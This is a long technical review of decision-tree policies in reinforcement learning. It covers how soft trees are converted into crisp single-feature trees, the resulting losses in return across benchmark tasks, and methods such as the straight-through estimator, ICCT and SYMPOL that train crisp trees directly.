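Tambwekar and colleagues show one person's policy beside a crisp version of the same policy after training. This is the right comparison, but they give only one example and don't measure how much of the original policy remains across all their trees.

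Hirota and colleagues show a noisy Lunar Lander tree before and after training. The two versions are easy to compare because each split uses one feature. The first contains two nearly redundant tests on the lander's angle. In the final tree, they highlight angular velocity, horizontal position and horizontal velocity. They don't say whether this tree began as a distilled one, but it shows that training and restructuring can replace tests, not just fine-tune their thresholds.

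The evidence that warm starts speed up learning is much better than the evidence that the expert's reasoning survives training. It would help to measure how many gates still rely mainly on the feature the expert chose, and how often the original and final trees pick the same action in the states the agent visits. An expert who needs to keep certain tests could freeze those gates and train the rest, at the risk of keeping a mistake.

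## Turning a soft tree into a crisp one, and what is lost

Anyone who wants to read the policy, such as an expert checking what training did to a set of rules, needs a crisp version of the trained tree. The usual method is to convert the soft tree after training, replacing every gate with a yes-or-no test on one feature and every leaf with one action. The conversion takes a fraction of a second and needs no further training. The crisp tree performed as well as the soft one in some experiments but could no longer do the task at all in others.

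### The conversion

Silva and colleagues call the procedure discretization, and some later papers call it crispification. It starts from a trained tree with gates $\sigma(\alpha(w\cdot x-\varphi))$:

1. Make each gate hard by letting the steepness $\alpha$ grow without limit. The gate is then 1 if $w\cdot x>\varphi$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Find the feature $k$ with the largest weight and set all the other weights to zero, which leaves the test $w_k x_k>\varphi$.
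3. Divide the threshold by the remaining weight, so that the test applies to the raw feature: $x_k>\varphi/w_k$.
4. Replace each leaf's probabilities with its most probable action.
5. Remove tests that can no longer affect the action, for example because the threshold lies outside the feature's possible range or because a test higher up has already settled the answer.

Steps 3 and 5 don't change what the tree does. The other three steps do.

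Tambwekar and colleagues work through the conversion on a tree with three gates. A gate with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 on the second and fourth features and a threshold of 0 becomes "is the second feature above 0?". In their example state, the soft tree gives the first action a probability of 0.62, and the crisp tree selects the same action. They cite Silva and colleagues for the claim that a policy can be converted this way without losing quality. The claim holds for one of Silva and colleagues' trees on CartPole, but their Lunar Lander results contradict it.

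### Signs, scales and averages

The phrase "largest weight" is ambiguous. Silva and colleagues write the choice as the maximum of the signed weights, as do Tambwekar and colleagues. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes the same procedure with absolute weights, which makes more sense. If a gate has weights of −2 and −0.1, the signed rule keeps the second feature, which hardly matters.

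A real gate shows how much depends on this. Marton and colleagues print the root of a soft CartPole tree:

$$\sigma(-1.14\,s_0-0.30\,s_1+0.94\,s_2+0.11\,s_3+0.99)$$

Here $s_0$ is the cart's position and $s_2$ is the pole's angle. Keeping the variable with the largest absolute weight gives the test "is the position below 0.87?". Keeping the one with the largest signed weight instead gives "is the angle above −1.05 radians?". A CartPole episode ends once the pole leans about 0.21 radians to either side, so every state passes the angle test and the node always sends it down the same branch.

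The position test uses "below" because the weight on position is negative. Dividing both sides of an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so $-1.14\,s_0>-0.99$ becomes $s_0<0.87$. Code that always writes "greater than" would send every state down the wrong branch at this node. A negative steepness causes the same reversal, and it can occur because some implementations train the steepness along with the weights without keeping it positive.

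Weights also depend on units. In the wildfire task, distances can reach 500, while the flags for the closer fire are 0 or 1. A weight of 0.02 on a distance can therefore add up to 10 to the sum, while a weight of 1 on a flag can add at most 1. The conversion would still keep the flag, because its weight is larger. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature over the states the agent visits makes the comparison fairer. Training on rescaled features has the same effect, but the thresholds then need converting back to the original units.

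The papers pay less attention to the average value of the features they drop. Setting a weight to zero treats the feature as if it were always zero. If the dropped features average $\bar{x}_j$, a better threshold is

$$\frac{\varphi-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\bar{x}_j}{w_k}$$

which keeps their typical contribution and loses only their variation.

### Two ways to change the action

Take a gate with weights (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), a threshold of 0 and a steepness of 1. In the state (−0.4, 0.5, 0.5), the weighted sum is −0.24 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.26, and the gate gives the left branch a probability of 0.565. The crisp test checks only whether the first feature is above 0. That feature is −0.4, so the state goes right.

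The gate was nearly undecided here, and it would be natural to blame its softness. But at a steepness of 10 the same gate gives 0.93 for the left branch, and at 100 it gives practically 1. The crisp test still goes right. Sharpening the gate only makes the soft tree more certain of the branch that the crisp tree won't take, because the error comes from dropping two features whose combined weight exceeded that of the one kept. (The corrected threshold would help if the second and third features really do average 0.5. It would be −0.83, and the state would go left.)

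Softness causes a different error. Suppose a gate is at 0.55, its left leaf gives action 1 a probability of 0.51, and its right leaf gives it 0.1. The mixture is

$$0.55\times0.51+0.45\times0.1=0.33$$

so the soft tree prefers action 2 by two to one. The crisp tree goes left, finds that 0.51 is just over a half, and always takes action 1. Here no feature has gone missing. The conversion rounded 0.55 up to 1, then rounded 0.51 up to 1, and the two small roundings reversed the decision. Steepness does matter in this case. The soft tree itself would switch to action 1 once the gate passed 0.976, which takes a steepness about 18 times higher.

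Hard routing also differs from picking the most probable leaf, the rule that Frosst and Hinton used. Suppose the root sends a probability of 0.55 to the left and 0.45 to the right. The next gate on the left splits its share almost evenly, while nearly all of the right's share reaches one leaf. That leaf on the right is the most probable, with a path probability of about 0.43, but a crisp tree goes left at the root and ends at a leaf with about 0.28. So a soft tree that already acts on its most probable leaf can change its behaviour when its gates become hard.

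### How node errors add up

How often a single test goes the wrong way depends on how concentrated the weights are. If the features are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally spread out, and the threshold is zero, the share of states in which the test on feature $k$ disagrees with the full weighted sum is

$$p=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{|w_k|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the weights (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), this gives 28%. For (0.95, 0.2, 0.2), it gives 9%.

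A state reaches the intended leaf only if every test along the path goes the right way. If each test goes the wrong way with probability $p$, independently of the others, the state reaches that leaf with probability $(1-p)^d$ on a path of $d$ tests.

| Error rate per test | 1 test | 3 tests | 5 tests | 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
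| 28% | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

So a depth-5 tree with weights as spread out as in the example would send four states in five to the wrong leaf. Fewer actions would be wrong, because a wrong leaf may still hold the right action, and often will when there are only two actions. Errors at neighbouring nodes are also unlikely to be independent. But a wrong action also leads to states that the soft tree rarely visited, where its gates and leaves had little training, so the loss in return can be larger than the table suggests.

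### Returns before and after

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, write that soft trees usually lose a significant amount of performance in the conversion. The size of the loss, called the discretization gap, varies enormously. These are the average returns that Silva and colleagues report for their four tasks:

| Task | Soft tree | Crisp tree | Soft rule list | Crisp rule list |
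|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 499.5 ± 0.8 | 500 ± 0 | 414.4 ± 63.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 ± 10.5 | −88 ± 20.4 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | −78.4 ± 32.2 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 ± 3.8 | −36.4 ± 2.6 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | −39.8 ± 1.8 |
| Zerglings | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 11.3 ± 1.4 | 0.7 ± 1.3 |

Converting the wildfire tree to a crisp one probably worked because the task suits single-feature tests. The fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest, and the crisp tree checks how far north or west a fire is and selects the action for that direction. It never uses the actions for south and east. Landing a spacecraft requires weighing speed against height and tilt against rotation, and conversion reduced the return on that task by 186 points.

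On the Zerglings task, the rule list was the best soft policy but became the worst crisp one. Lists may be especially fragile because, if conversion turns an early rule into a test that nearly every state passes, the rules after it almost never apply. In the soft list, that early rule would have only partly determined each decision. Someone comparing soft returns would have chosen the list, even though the tree had higher returns after conversion.

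Silva and colleagues call their crisp trees competitive with the best neural network, which is fair for CartPole and wildfire tracking but not for Lunar Lander, where the tree scored −88 and the network 87.7. They also credit the crisp policy with a threefold improvement on Lunar Lander over a tree fitted to recorded actions, which scored −280.9. That ratio means little because both returns are negative and both policies fail to land.

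*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* adds six tasks in which the action is a number, such as a force or a steering angle. Each leaf stores an average action instead of a probability for each action. All the soft trees learned with Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. The returns are averages over five seeds.

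| Task | Leaves | Soft tree | Crisp tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 2 | 1000.0 | 5.0 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 8 | 226.4 | −451.6 |
| Lane keeping | 16 | 464.7 | −43,526 |
| Traffic on a one-lane ring | 16 | 120.9 | 68.1 |
| Traffic on a multi-lane ring | 16 | 1248.0 | 664.5 |
| Traffic on a figure-8 road | 16 | 1033.2 | 322.9 |

Every crisp tree did much worse. Inverted Pendulum is the most informative case because its tree had only one gate, so errors could not build up with depth. In another version of that tree, each of the two leaves held a formula for the force instead of a fixed value. The conversion changed only the gate and left the formulas intact, but the return still fell from 1000 to 84.

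Marton and colleagues measured the gap again by converting the soft trees they had trained with PPO and A2C.

| Task | Soft, PPO | Crisp, PPO | Soft, A2C | Crisp, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 11 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −85 | −427 |
| Lunar Lander | −124 | −221 | −159 | −396 |
| MountainCar, continuous | −4 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1343 | −201 | −1137 |

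On MountainCar, the soft and crisp trees score almost the same, but only because the soft trees had already failed at the task. A CartPole agent that always pushes in the same direction lasts about ten steps, so the A2C trees that scored 11 may have pushed in one direction almost all the time.

Returns fell even in the small grid worlds of MiniGrid, which ought to be easier to convert because their features are categories and a test such as "is there lava ahead?" needs only one of them. They dropped from 0.966 to 0.662 in an empty room, from 0.959 to 0.654 in a task with a key and a door, from 0.839 to 0.262 in the smaller of two rooms with lava, and from 0.953 to 0.381 in the larger. The crisp tree came close to the soft one only in DistShift, with 0.932 against 0.954. The map there never changes in training, and an agent can solve it by following a wall.

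Marton and colleagues compared the soft tree's return in validation episodes with the crisp tree's return in test episodes. Because reward scales differ between tasks, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the returns. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. For the PPO trees, d was 4.1 on CartPole, 1.0 on Acrobot, 2.3 on Lunar Lander, 0.7 on MountainCar and 7.6 on Pendulum, an average of 3.1 across the five tasks. Part of the difference could come from the change of episodes, but that part must be small, because the same calculation gave 0.04 for soft trees that stayed soft.

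The average of 3.1 shows that the loss was consistent, but it is a poor measure of how much each loss matters. MountainCar has a fairly large d after a drop of only six points, because its returns barely varied. Acrobot's return fell by more than a hundred points, but its d is only 1.0, probably because some crisp trees did far worse than others.

### Why CartPole survived once

Making the soft tree crisp lowered its CartPole return from 500 to 499.5 for Silva and colleagues, and from 500 to 128 for Marton and colleagues. The losses can differ this much partly because 500 is the maximum score, so a policy that barely keeps the pole up for 500 steps scores the same as one that would keep it up forever. The soft tree's return therefore doesn't show how much error the tree can take before the pole falls.

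The trees also differed greatly in size. Silva and colleagues' best CartPole tree had two leaves, so conversion could introduce an error at only one gate. Marton and colleagues' tuned tree had 127 gates and 128 leaves, and an average of only 14 of those 255 nodes remained after conversion and the removal of redundant tests.

It isn't certain which tree scored 499.5. The paper's drawing of the full crisp CartPole tree has two redundant tests, so it can't come from a tree with one gate. Silva and colleagues write that they converted "the best agents", which could mean all five seeds of the best size or a selection among them. If they selected, 499.5 shows what the conversion can achieve on CartPole, and 128 is closer to what to expect from an ordinary run.

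Marton and colleagues used gates that can output exactly 0 or 1, and chose each gate's features with entmax, a relative of softmax that can set small weights to exactly zero. Both choices should have made the tree easier to convert, but the soft temperature they settled on counteracted this.

Depth seems the most likely reason for the difference, because errors add up along a path. It can't be the only reason, since Silva and colleagues' best CartPole rule list had only two rules and its return still fell to 414, with a wide spread. Converting trees of every depth from the same training setup would settle the question, but neither paper reports this. Silva and colleagues trained trees of many sizes, but they show how size affects returns only for the soft trees.

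### What goes besides return

The first loss is the ability to mix actions. In Lunar Lander, the main engine is either on or off at each step, but a soft policy that fires it on 30% of steps gets roughly 30% thrust. A leaf in a crisp tree always chooses the same action, so it fires the engine either every time it is reached or never. The crisp tree can approximate partial thrust by switching between leaves as the lander speeds up and slows down, but this requires additional tests, which the conversion does not add.

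The same thing happens more visibly when the action is a number. A soft tree with one gate and two leaves can output any force between the two leaf values, depending on a weighted sum of all the features. On the Inverted Pendulum, this makes it a smooth controller that pushes harder the further the system is from balance. After conversion, the tree can output only two forces and switches between them based on one feature. A tree trained as crisp from the start needed 32 leaves to score 984 on this task, which suggests that a crisp tree needs many leaves to do what the soft tree does with one gate.

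Reducing each test to a single feature also loses interactions between features. Whether a falling lander should fire its engine depends on speed and height together, so a test on either alone gives the wrong answer in many states, and a tree needs many such tests to compensate. On Lunar Lander, according to *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024), single-feature trees produced by VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves to exceed a return of 200, while a tree with crisp oblique tests did somewhat better with 32 leaves.

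Converting the tree also hides how sure the policy was. Gates at 0.55 and 0.99 both become yes-or-no tests, and leaves that gave an action probability 0.51 or 0.99 now always choose it. The reader can no longer see where the agent could easily have done something else.

Even when the crisp tree earns the same return as the soft one, it may not describe the soft tree's behavior. Two policies can both balance a pole for 500 steps while pushing in opposite directions in a good share of the states. This isn't a problem if the crisp tree is the one deployed, because its rules are exactly the policy being run. But anyone who deploys the soft tree and uses the crisp one to explain it is explaining a different policy. Comparing returns won't show how much the two differ, but counting how often they choose the same action in the states the deployed policy visits will.

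### Sharpening the tree before conversion

Raising the steepness during training lets gradient descent adapt the tree to hard gates. In the example with the gate at 0.55, the soft tree would gradually shift towards action 1 as the gate sharpened. If action 1 is a poor choice there, returns drop, and training can change the leaf before conversion makes the error permanent. Moayyedi and Yang's temperature schedule takes a similar approach.

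Raising the steepness does not always make the gates crisper, because training can cancel the rise by shrinking the weights and threshold. Checking the gates' outputs is therefore better than checking the steepness setting. A simple check is to count the visited states that leave a gate between 0.05 and 0.95. If there are many, the conversion will round off intermediate values that the policy relies on.

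Sharpening can also make training unstable. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* uses a softmax to choose each gate's feature and keeps the temperature at 1, because a temperature near zero makes the gradients vary widely. Steeper gates also cannot fix the error in the example with the weights (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), because that error comes from the dropped features.

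Sparsity penalties push small weights toward zero. The best known is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, multiplied by a chosen strength. In practice, gradient descent brings many of the small weights close to zero but not exactly to it. This makes the tree harder to read as it stands, because every leftover weight is still part of the test. It hardly matters if the tree is about to be converted, since removing a weight of 0.001 changes very little.

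The L1 penalty can also undo part of the sharpening in a soft tree, because shrinking all of a gate's weights lowers the penalty but makes the gate softer. For example, a gate with weights (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) has a penalty proportional to 1.6. Halving the weights to (0.3, 0.25, 0.25) halves the penalty but leaves the three features as evenly mixed as before. This kind of shrinking doesn't lower penalties on each feature's share of the total weight, such as the one Yang uses.

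Exact zeros in the gate weights are not enough to make the conversion harmless, as the entmax trees of Marton and colleagues show. Silva and colleagues give one reason, which is that a gate with a single nonzero weight still outputs a probability. The tree needs steep gates as well as concentrated weights. The crisp tree will almost always act like the soft one if every gate has only one nonzero weight, every visited state lies well outside the soft band around the threshold, and every leaf strongly prefers one action.

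Random noise can also push a tree towards definite choices. Gumbel-softmax adds noise to the scores before the softmax, so that training tries different features and settles on those that work. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* tested it on trees with formulas in their leaves. Removing the noise and making the choices hard lowered the average return in five of six comparisons. On Lunar Lander, for example, the return fell from 161.7 to 62.3 with two features per formula, and from 113.2 to −20.1 with one. In the sixth, on lane keeping, it rose from −853 to −658, but both versions failed the task. The spreads were wide throughout, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

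### Choosing and repairing the crisp tree

The easiest precaution is to judge the training run by the returns of the crisp tree. Vos and Verwer do this in their method, which trains trees that already have crisp tests but keep mixed actions in the leaves. Every ten rounds, they make a copy in which each leaf has one action and test it on separate episodes. At the end, they keep the best copy from the whole run. The same routine can be used with a soft tree, with the full conversion done at each check. It requires some extra episodes, but it guards against a late update that improves the soft tree and ruins the crisp one. It would also have led to choosing the tree over the rule list on the Zerglings task. It can't help if no crisp copy performs well.

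The crisp tree can be repaired in several ways after the conversion, although the large gaps reported by Silva and colleagues and by Marton and colleagues come from trees without such repairs. The simplest repair is to choose the leaf actions again. This involves recording the states the soft tree visits as it plays, sending each one through the crisp tests, and giving each leaf the action that the soft tree took most often in the states that reach it. In the example with leaves at 0.51 and 0.1, the left leaf would switch to action 2 if most of its states had gates below 0.976. This corrects leaves whose preferences give a different action alone than they did as part of the soft tree's mixture.

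The leaves of the crisp tree can also be trained on reward instead of by imitation. A policy gradient can adjust the leaf probabilities while the tests stay fixed, provided that each leaf starts with some chance of every action. A leaf that gives one action a probability of 1 never tries the others, so it cannot learn from them. Vos and Verwer cite an earlier method by Likmeta and colleagues that also trains only the leaves by gradient descent, with tests supplied by experts. However, if a test uses the wrong feature, no choice of leaf actions can separate the states that the test groups together.

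Converting in two stages keeps the thresholds adjustable for longer. The first stage reduces each gate to one feature but leaves it soft. Training on reward then continues, so the thresholds and leaves can adapt to the loss of the other features. The second stage makes the gates hard. Each gate's feature, however, is fixed after the first stage.

The most thorough repair is to discard the converted tests and fit a new crisp tree to the old policy's behaviour, but if done carelessly this gives worse results than conversion. Silva and colleagues fitted ordinary decision trees to states and actions recorded from the best policy in each task. These trees scored lower than the converted trees on all four tasks: 66.3 on CartPole, −280.9 on Lunar Lander, −67.9 on wildfire tracking and −3.0 on Zerglings. The training data came only from states that the best policy visited, a weakness that DAgger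 addresses.

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, DAgger greatly improved the scores of trees trained to imitate a large neural network on continuous tasks. Trees fitted to recorded data scored −285.5 on Lunar Lander and −359.0 on lane keeping. With DAgger, they scored 184.7 and 395.2. The lane-keeping tree had 16 leaves, as many as the converted soft tree that scored −43,526. A soft tree could also serve as the teacher, but a network works at least as well, so there is little reason to train a soft tree first if the plan is to fit a crisp tree with DAgger afterward.

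## Training with crisp single-feature splits from the start

A tree that is crisp throughout training doesn't lose return to conversion, because it never needs converting. Researchers softened the tests because yes-or-no tests provide no useful gradient for training. ICCT and SYMPOL run a crisp tree but compute its gradients as if the tests were soft. DTPO repeatedly refits the tree instead of passing gradients through the tests.

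### A hard step with a soft gradient

Suppose a gate has the value 0.6. In the forward pass, when the tree chooses an action, the program rounds 0.6 up to 1 and sends the state left. In the backward pass, when it computes gradients, it uses the sigmoid's derivative, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, in place of the rounded gate's true derivative of 0.

This substitution is the straight-through estimator. In code it takes one line:

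$$h = h_{\text{hard}} + h_{\text{soft}} - \text{stop}(h_{\text{soft}})$$

Here "stop" keeps a number's value but makes the software treat it as a constant. For the gate above, the value is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1, while the gradient comes only from the middle term. The name comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), a study of networks whose units make random yes-or-no decisions. The version in that paper also copies the gradient past the sigmoid, which amounts to using 1 in place of 0.24.

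The straight-through estimator's main advantage for trees is that soft gates no longer cause problems at conversion. An ordinary soft tree needs steep gates to behave much the same once converted to a crisp tree, but steep gates provide almost no gradient. With the estimator, the forward pass is crisp at any steepness, so the gates in the backward pass can stay as soft as training requires.

The price is a biased gradient. For a gate that picks its branch at random, Bengio and colleagues derive the exact gradient of the expected loss with respect to the sigmoid's input:

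$$g(1-g)\,\big[L(\text{left})-L(\text{right})\big]$$

The straight-through estimator keeps the factor $g(1-g)$ but never evaluates the other branch, so it has to approximate the difference in brackets. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains that the estimator uses a linear approximation based on the slope of the loss at the choice made.

That estimate can have the wrong sign. For example, suppose a gate chooses between two leaves that output forces of 3 (left) and 0 (right). The best force is 2, and the loss is the squared distance from it, so the loss is 1 for the left leaf and 4 for the right. The gate's value is 0.6, which selects the left leaf. At a force of 3, the loss rises by 2 per unit of force. The estimator multiplies this slope by the 3-unit gap between the leaves and gets +6, but the true difference in loss, left minus right, is −3. Gradient descent therefore moves the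 gate towards the worse leaf. Once the gate's value drops below 0.5, the force is 0, the slope is −4 and the estimate is −12, so the gate moves back. It may keep crossing the threshold in both directions.

In *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, Yang and Aamodt (2025) describe both symptoms, wrong directions and oscillation at rounding boundaries, in neural networks with rounded weights. They still conjecture that the estimator is good enough for a wide range of networks and data. In a tree, the leaves also correct some of the damage, because the same slope pulls the left leaf's force from 3 towards 2, and the misleading slope disappears once the force reaches 2.

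Averaging the slopes at the two leaves would give (6 − 12)/2 = −3, which is exact here because the loss is quadratic. ReinMax, a 2023 estimator, uses this idea, but its gradients are noisier. Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the plain estimator while training a generative model. ICCT and SYMPOL both use the plain estimator.

The slope is less of a problem when the policy chooses among fixed actions, because an action's probability is linear in any single gate, so the slope equals the difference between the branches. But the other gates are held at their rounded values, so the slope for each gate on the path reflects only the difference between the leaf that the state reached and the leaf it would have reached if that test alone had gone the other way. Gates off the path get no gradient from that state, whereas in a soft tree they would all get a small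 one.

*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) proves that training converges for some choices of substitute derivative, assuming unlimited data. It also shows that the guarantee fails near certain local minima if the substitute is 1. Neither ICCT nor SYMPOL has a comparable proof for trees, so the evidence for them is the returns they achieve.

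### ICCT: hard tests with formulas in the leaves

Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) choose numerical actions such as a steering angle. They first appeared in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022). Paleja, Chen and colleagues extended the work in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. Many of the conversion losses reported in the previous section come from that second paper.

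Each node has one weight per feature, like a soft tree's gate, but makes two hard choices every time it handles a state. Take weights of (2, 1), a threshold of 1, a steepness of 1 and the state (2, 3):

1. Choose the feature. A softmax of the absolute weights gives (0.73, 0.27), and the program turns this into (1, 0). Only the first feature counts, and the sum is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.
2. Choose the branch. The sigmoid of 3 is 0.95, and the program rounds it to 1. The state goes left.

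Both steps use the straight-through estimator. The second weight doesn't affect the decision, but it still gets a gradient through the softmax and can grow until the node splits on its feature instead. This switch is abrupt, and because the node has one threshold setting for all its features, the new feature starts with a value that was trained for the old one.

After the tests, the state reaches a leaf. In the simplest version, this holds a fixed action. In the others, it holds a linear controller, which computes a weighted sum of some features plus a constant. The experimenter sets how many features each controller may use, and training selects them with another hard choice. Noise around the leaf's output lets the agent explore, and the finished tree omits it.

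Paleja and colleagues trained these trees with Soft Actor-Critic on the same six tasks as the soft trees. The table gives average returns over five seeds, with the number of parameters in brackets.

| Task | Fixed leaves | Two features per formula | All features | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 984.0 (125) | 1000.0 (29) | 1000.0 (13) | 1000.0 (67,329) |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 192.4 (157) | 258.4 (101) | 300.5 (165) | 298.5 (68,610) |
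| Lane keeping | 374.2 (61) | 458.5 (125) | 476.6 (253) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Traffic on a one-lane ring | 120.5 (61) | 121.9 (125) | 120.7 (765) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Traffic on a multi-lane ring | 1271.7 (77) | 1280.4 (205) | 1248.6 (2,189) | 1011.9 (83,458) |
| Traffic on a figure-8 road | 1003.8 (61) | 1088.6 (125) | 994.1 (509) | 1104.3 (73,473) |

The fixed-leaf ICCTs give the cleanest comparison with conversion. In the four driving tasks, they had as many leaves and parameters as the converted soft trees, so the two kinds of tree differed only in how training produced them. On lane keeping, the converted tree scored −43,526 and the ICCT scored 374. On the multi-lane ring, the converted tree scored 665 and the ICCT scored 1,272. Small crisp trees could evidently do these tasks well, but conversion did not produce good ones.

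Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs gain up to 33% over networks while using 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, but both advantages are smaller against a medium-sized network. The 33% matches a comparison on the multi-lane ring between the best ICCT and the average of three networks, one of which scored only 646. A medium-sized network with 3,266 parameters scored 1,239.5 there, about 3% below the best tree. It has about 16 times as many parameters as the tree with two features per formula, so the tree is still much smaller.

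Imitation also produced strong results. Fixed-leaf ICCTs scored higher than crisp trees trained with DAgger on three of the six tasks and lower on the other three. A DAgger tree with 16 leaves had the best score of any method on the figure-8 road, 1,113.8. In such cases, ICCTs still have the advantage of needing no teacher.

Paleja and colleagues also tested the trees on a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, where a car must enter by one ramp and exit by another. A tree with four leaves and two features per formula had the highest return, 911, and attempted no unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. A network with 862 parameters also attempted none and scored 901. A four-leaf tree with one feature per formula attempted 30. These counts are of attempts because the simulator prevents actual crashes. Each policy was tested for only ten episodes, and the best tree was chosen from five,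 so its lack of unsafe attempts may be partly due to selection.

### How readable is a formula in a leaf?

One leaf in a Lunar Lander tree applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the lander is rotating in the positive direction. Its formulas are

$$\text{main engine} = 2.1\times\text{angle}+0.2, \qquad \text{side engines} = 9.8\times\text{angle}-0.5$$

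This is easy to follow. Within this set of states, both outputs rise with the tilt, and the side engines respond almost five times as strongly. An engineer could question or change the value 9.8.

With more features, the formula has the same drawback as an oblique split, since it adds quantities in different units. On the multi-lane ring, the parameter counts imply 66 features, so a leaf with full formulas for both actions holds 134 numbers. Nobody could read 16 such leaves, even if the tests above them are clear. Vos and Verwer object to ICCTs on these grounds, and they are clearly right about the full formulas.

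The number of leaves can therefore be a misleading measure of a tree's simplicity. On Inverted Pendulum, the version with full formulas needs only two leaves, but each is a complete controller that uses all four features, and the tree only switches between them. A fairer way to compare readability is to count the numbers someone must read to explain one decision, including those in the leaf.

Restricting each formula to one or two features seems a good compromise. On Lunar Lander with eight leaves, one feature per formula gave a return of 190, two gave 258 (enough to solve the task), three gave 276 and all eight gave 300. In the traffic tasks, fixed leaves did nearly as well as formulas on the two rings, but two-feature formulas helped on the figure-8 road.

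### SYMPOL: a crisp tree trained with PPO

Marton and colleagues keep the leaves simple in SYMPOL (symbolic tree-based on-policy reinforcement learning). SYMPOL extends GradTree, their earlier method for training crisp trees on fixed data sets. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents both as parts of one line of work.

An ordinary tree stores one feature and one threshold per node. SYMPOL stores a score and a threshold for every feature at every node, which Marton and colleagues call the dense form. A hardmax then changes the scores into a 1 for the highest and a 0 for the rest. If feature $j$ wins at a node, the test is

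$$S(x) = \text{round}\big(\sigma(x_j-\tau_j)\big)$$

where $\tau_j$ is that feature's own threshold. The state takes one branch if the result is 1 and the other if it is 0. The straight-through estimator replaces the derivatives of both the hardmax and the rounding.

For CartPole at depth 7, the dense form has 127 nodes with four scores and four thresholds each, or 1,016 numbers in total. Each node uses only one threshold at a time, but the spare ones are useful when it changes features. If a node switches from the cart's position to the pole's angle, it uses the angle's own threshold instead of one left over from a feature with a different range.

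Each leaf stores probabilities for the actions, or a mean if the action is a number. The tree can be used as an ordinary crisp tree after every update, and PPO trains it the same way it trains a neural network.

### Keeping the crisp tree stable

If the root of a crisp tree switches to a different feature, many states suddenly reach parts of the tree that were trained on other states. Marton and colleagues use three measures to counter this, along with a neural network as the critic.

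The first is a growing rollout, in which the number of steps the agent takes between updates doubles in stages until it reaches 128 times its starting value, for example from 128 to 16,384. Short rollouts allow quick corrections early in training, when the policy is poor. Longer rollouts later cover a wider range of states before the tree changes. The batch size for each gradient step grows at the same rate, which makes the gradients less noisy.

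Weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters towards zero, applies to the feature scores and the leaves but not to the thresholds. Shrinking the scores makes it easier for a node to switch features during training. Suppose a node compares two features with scores of 5 and 1. The softmax used in the backward pass gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, so the factor $p(1-p)$ in the gradient is only 0.018. If decay shrinks the scores to 1 and 0.2, the factor rises to 0.21, and the second feature has a much better chance of replacing the first.

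Marton and colleagues removed these measures one at a time. With a fixed rollout, the return fell from −57 to −178 on Lunar Lander and from 94 to −144 on continuous MountainCar. With a fixed batch size, these returns fell to −321 and −1,819. Without weight decay, the return on CartPole fell from 500 to 416, and on MountainCar it fell to 0. (The paper gives the same Pendulum score, −434.4, for the fixed rollout and the fixed batch size, which may be an error.) The straight-through estimator alone would therefore not have produced the published results, and much of the method's success comes from controlling how quickly the tree can change.

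### No gap, but still a loss

The table compares SYMPOL with a neural network and with crisp trees of depth 5 trained to imitate the network with a version of DAgger. The imitating trees averaged 60.3 nodes, compared with 50.5 for SYMPOL. All returns come from PPO training with a million steps.

| Task | SYMPOL | Network | Tree imitating the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 446 |
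| Acrobot | −80 | −72 | −97 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | 241 | −197 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 95 | 97 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 | −1251 |

SYMPOL matches or nearly matches the network on three tasks, falls behind on Pendulum and fails on Lunar Lander. It has no discretization gap on any of them, because the same tree is used in training and deployment. The gap only measures performance lost when a trained policy is converted to a discrete tree, so a tree with no gap can still perform worse than a network.

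On Lunar Lander, a network scored 241 and a soft tree converted to a crisp one scored −221 in the same experiments, a gap of 462 points. Conversion caused 97 points of that gap, and the soft tree was already 365 points below the network before it. SYMPOL, which trains a crisp tree directly, recovered 164 of the 462 points, or about a third. On Pendulum, it recovered most of the loss, 1,020 of the 1,152 points between the converted tree and the network.

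Marton and colleagues summarize the gap between SYMPOL's validation and test returns with a Cohen's d of −0.019. This is an average of values ranging from −1.04 on MountainCar to 0.47 on Pendulum, which cancel out. On Lunar Lander, the return was −9 in validation and −57 in testing. The tree was the same in both, so these differences reflect the choice of settings based on validation returns and chance variation between episodes.

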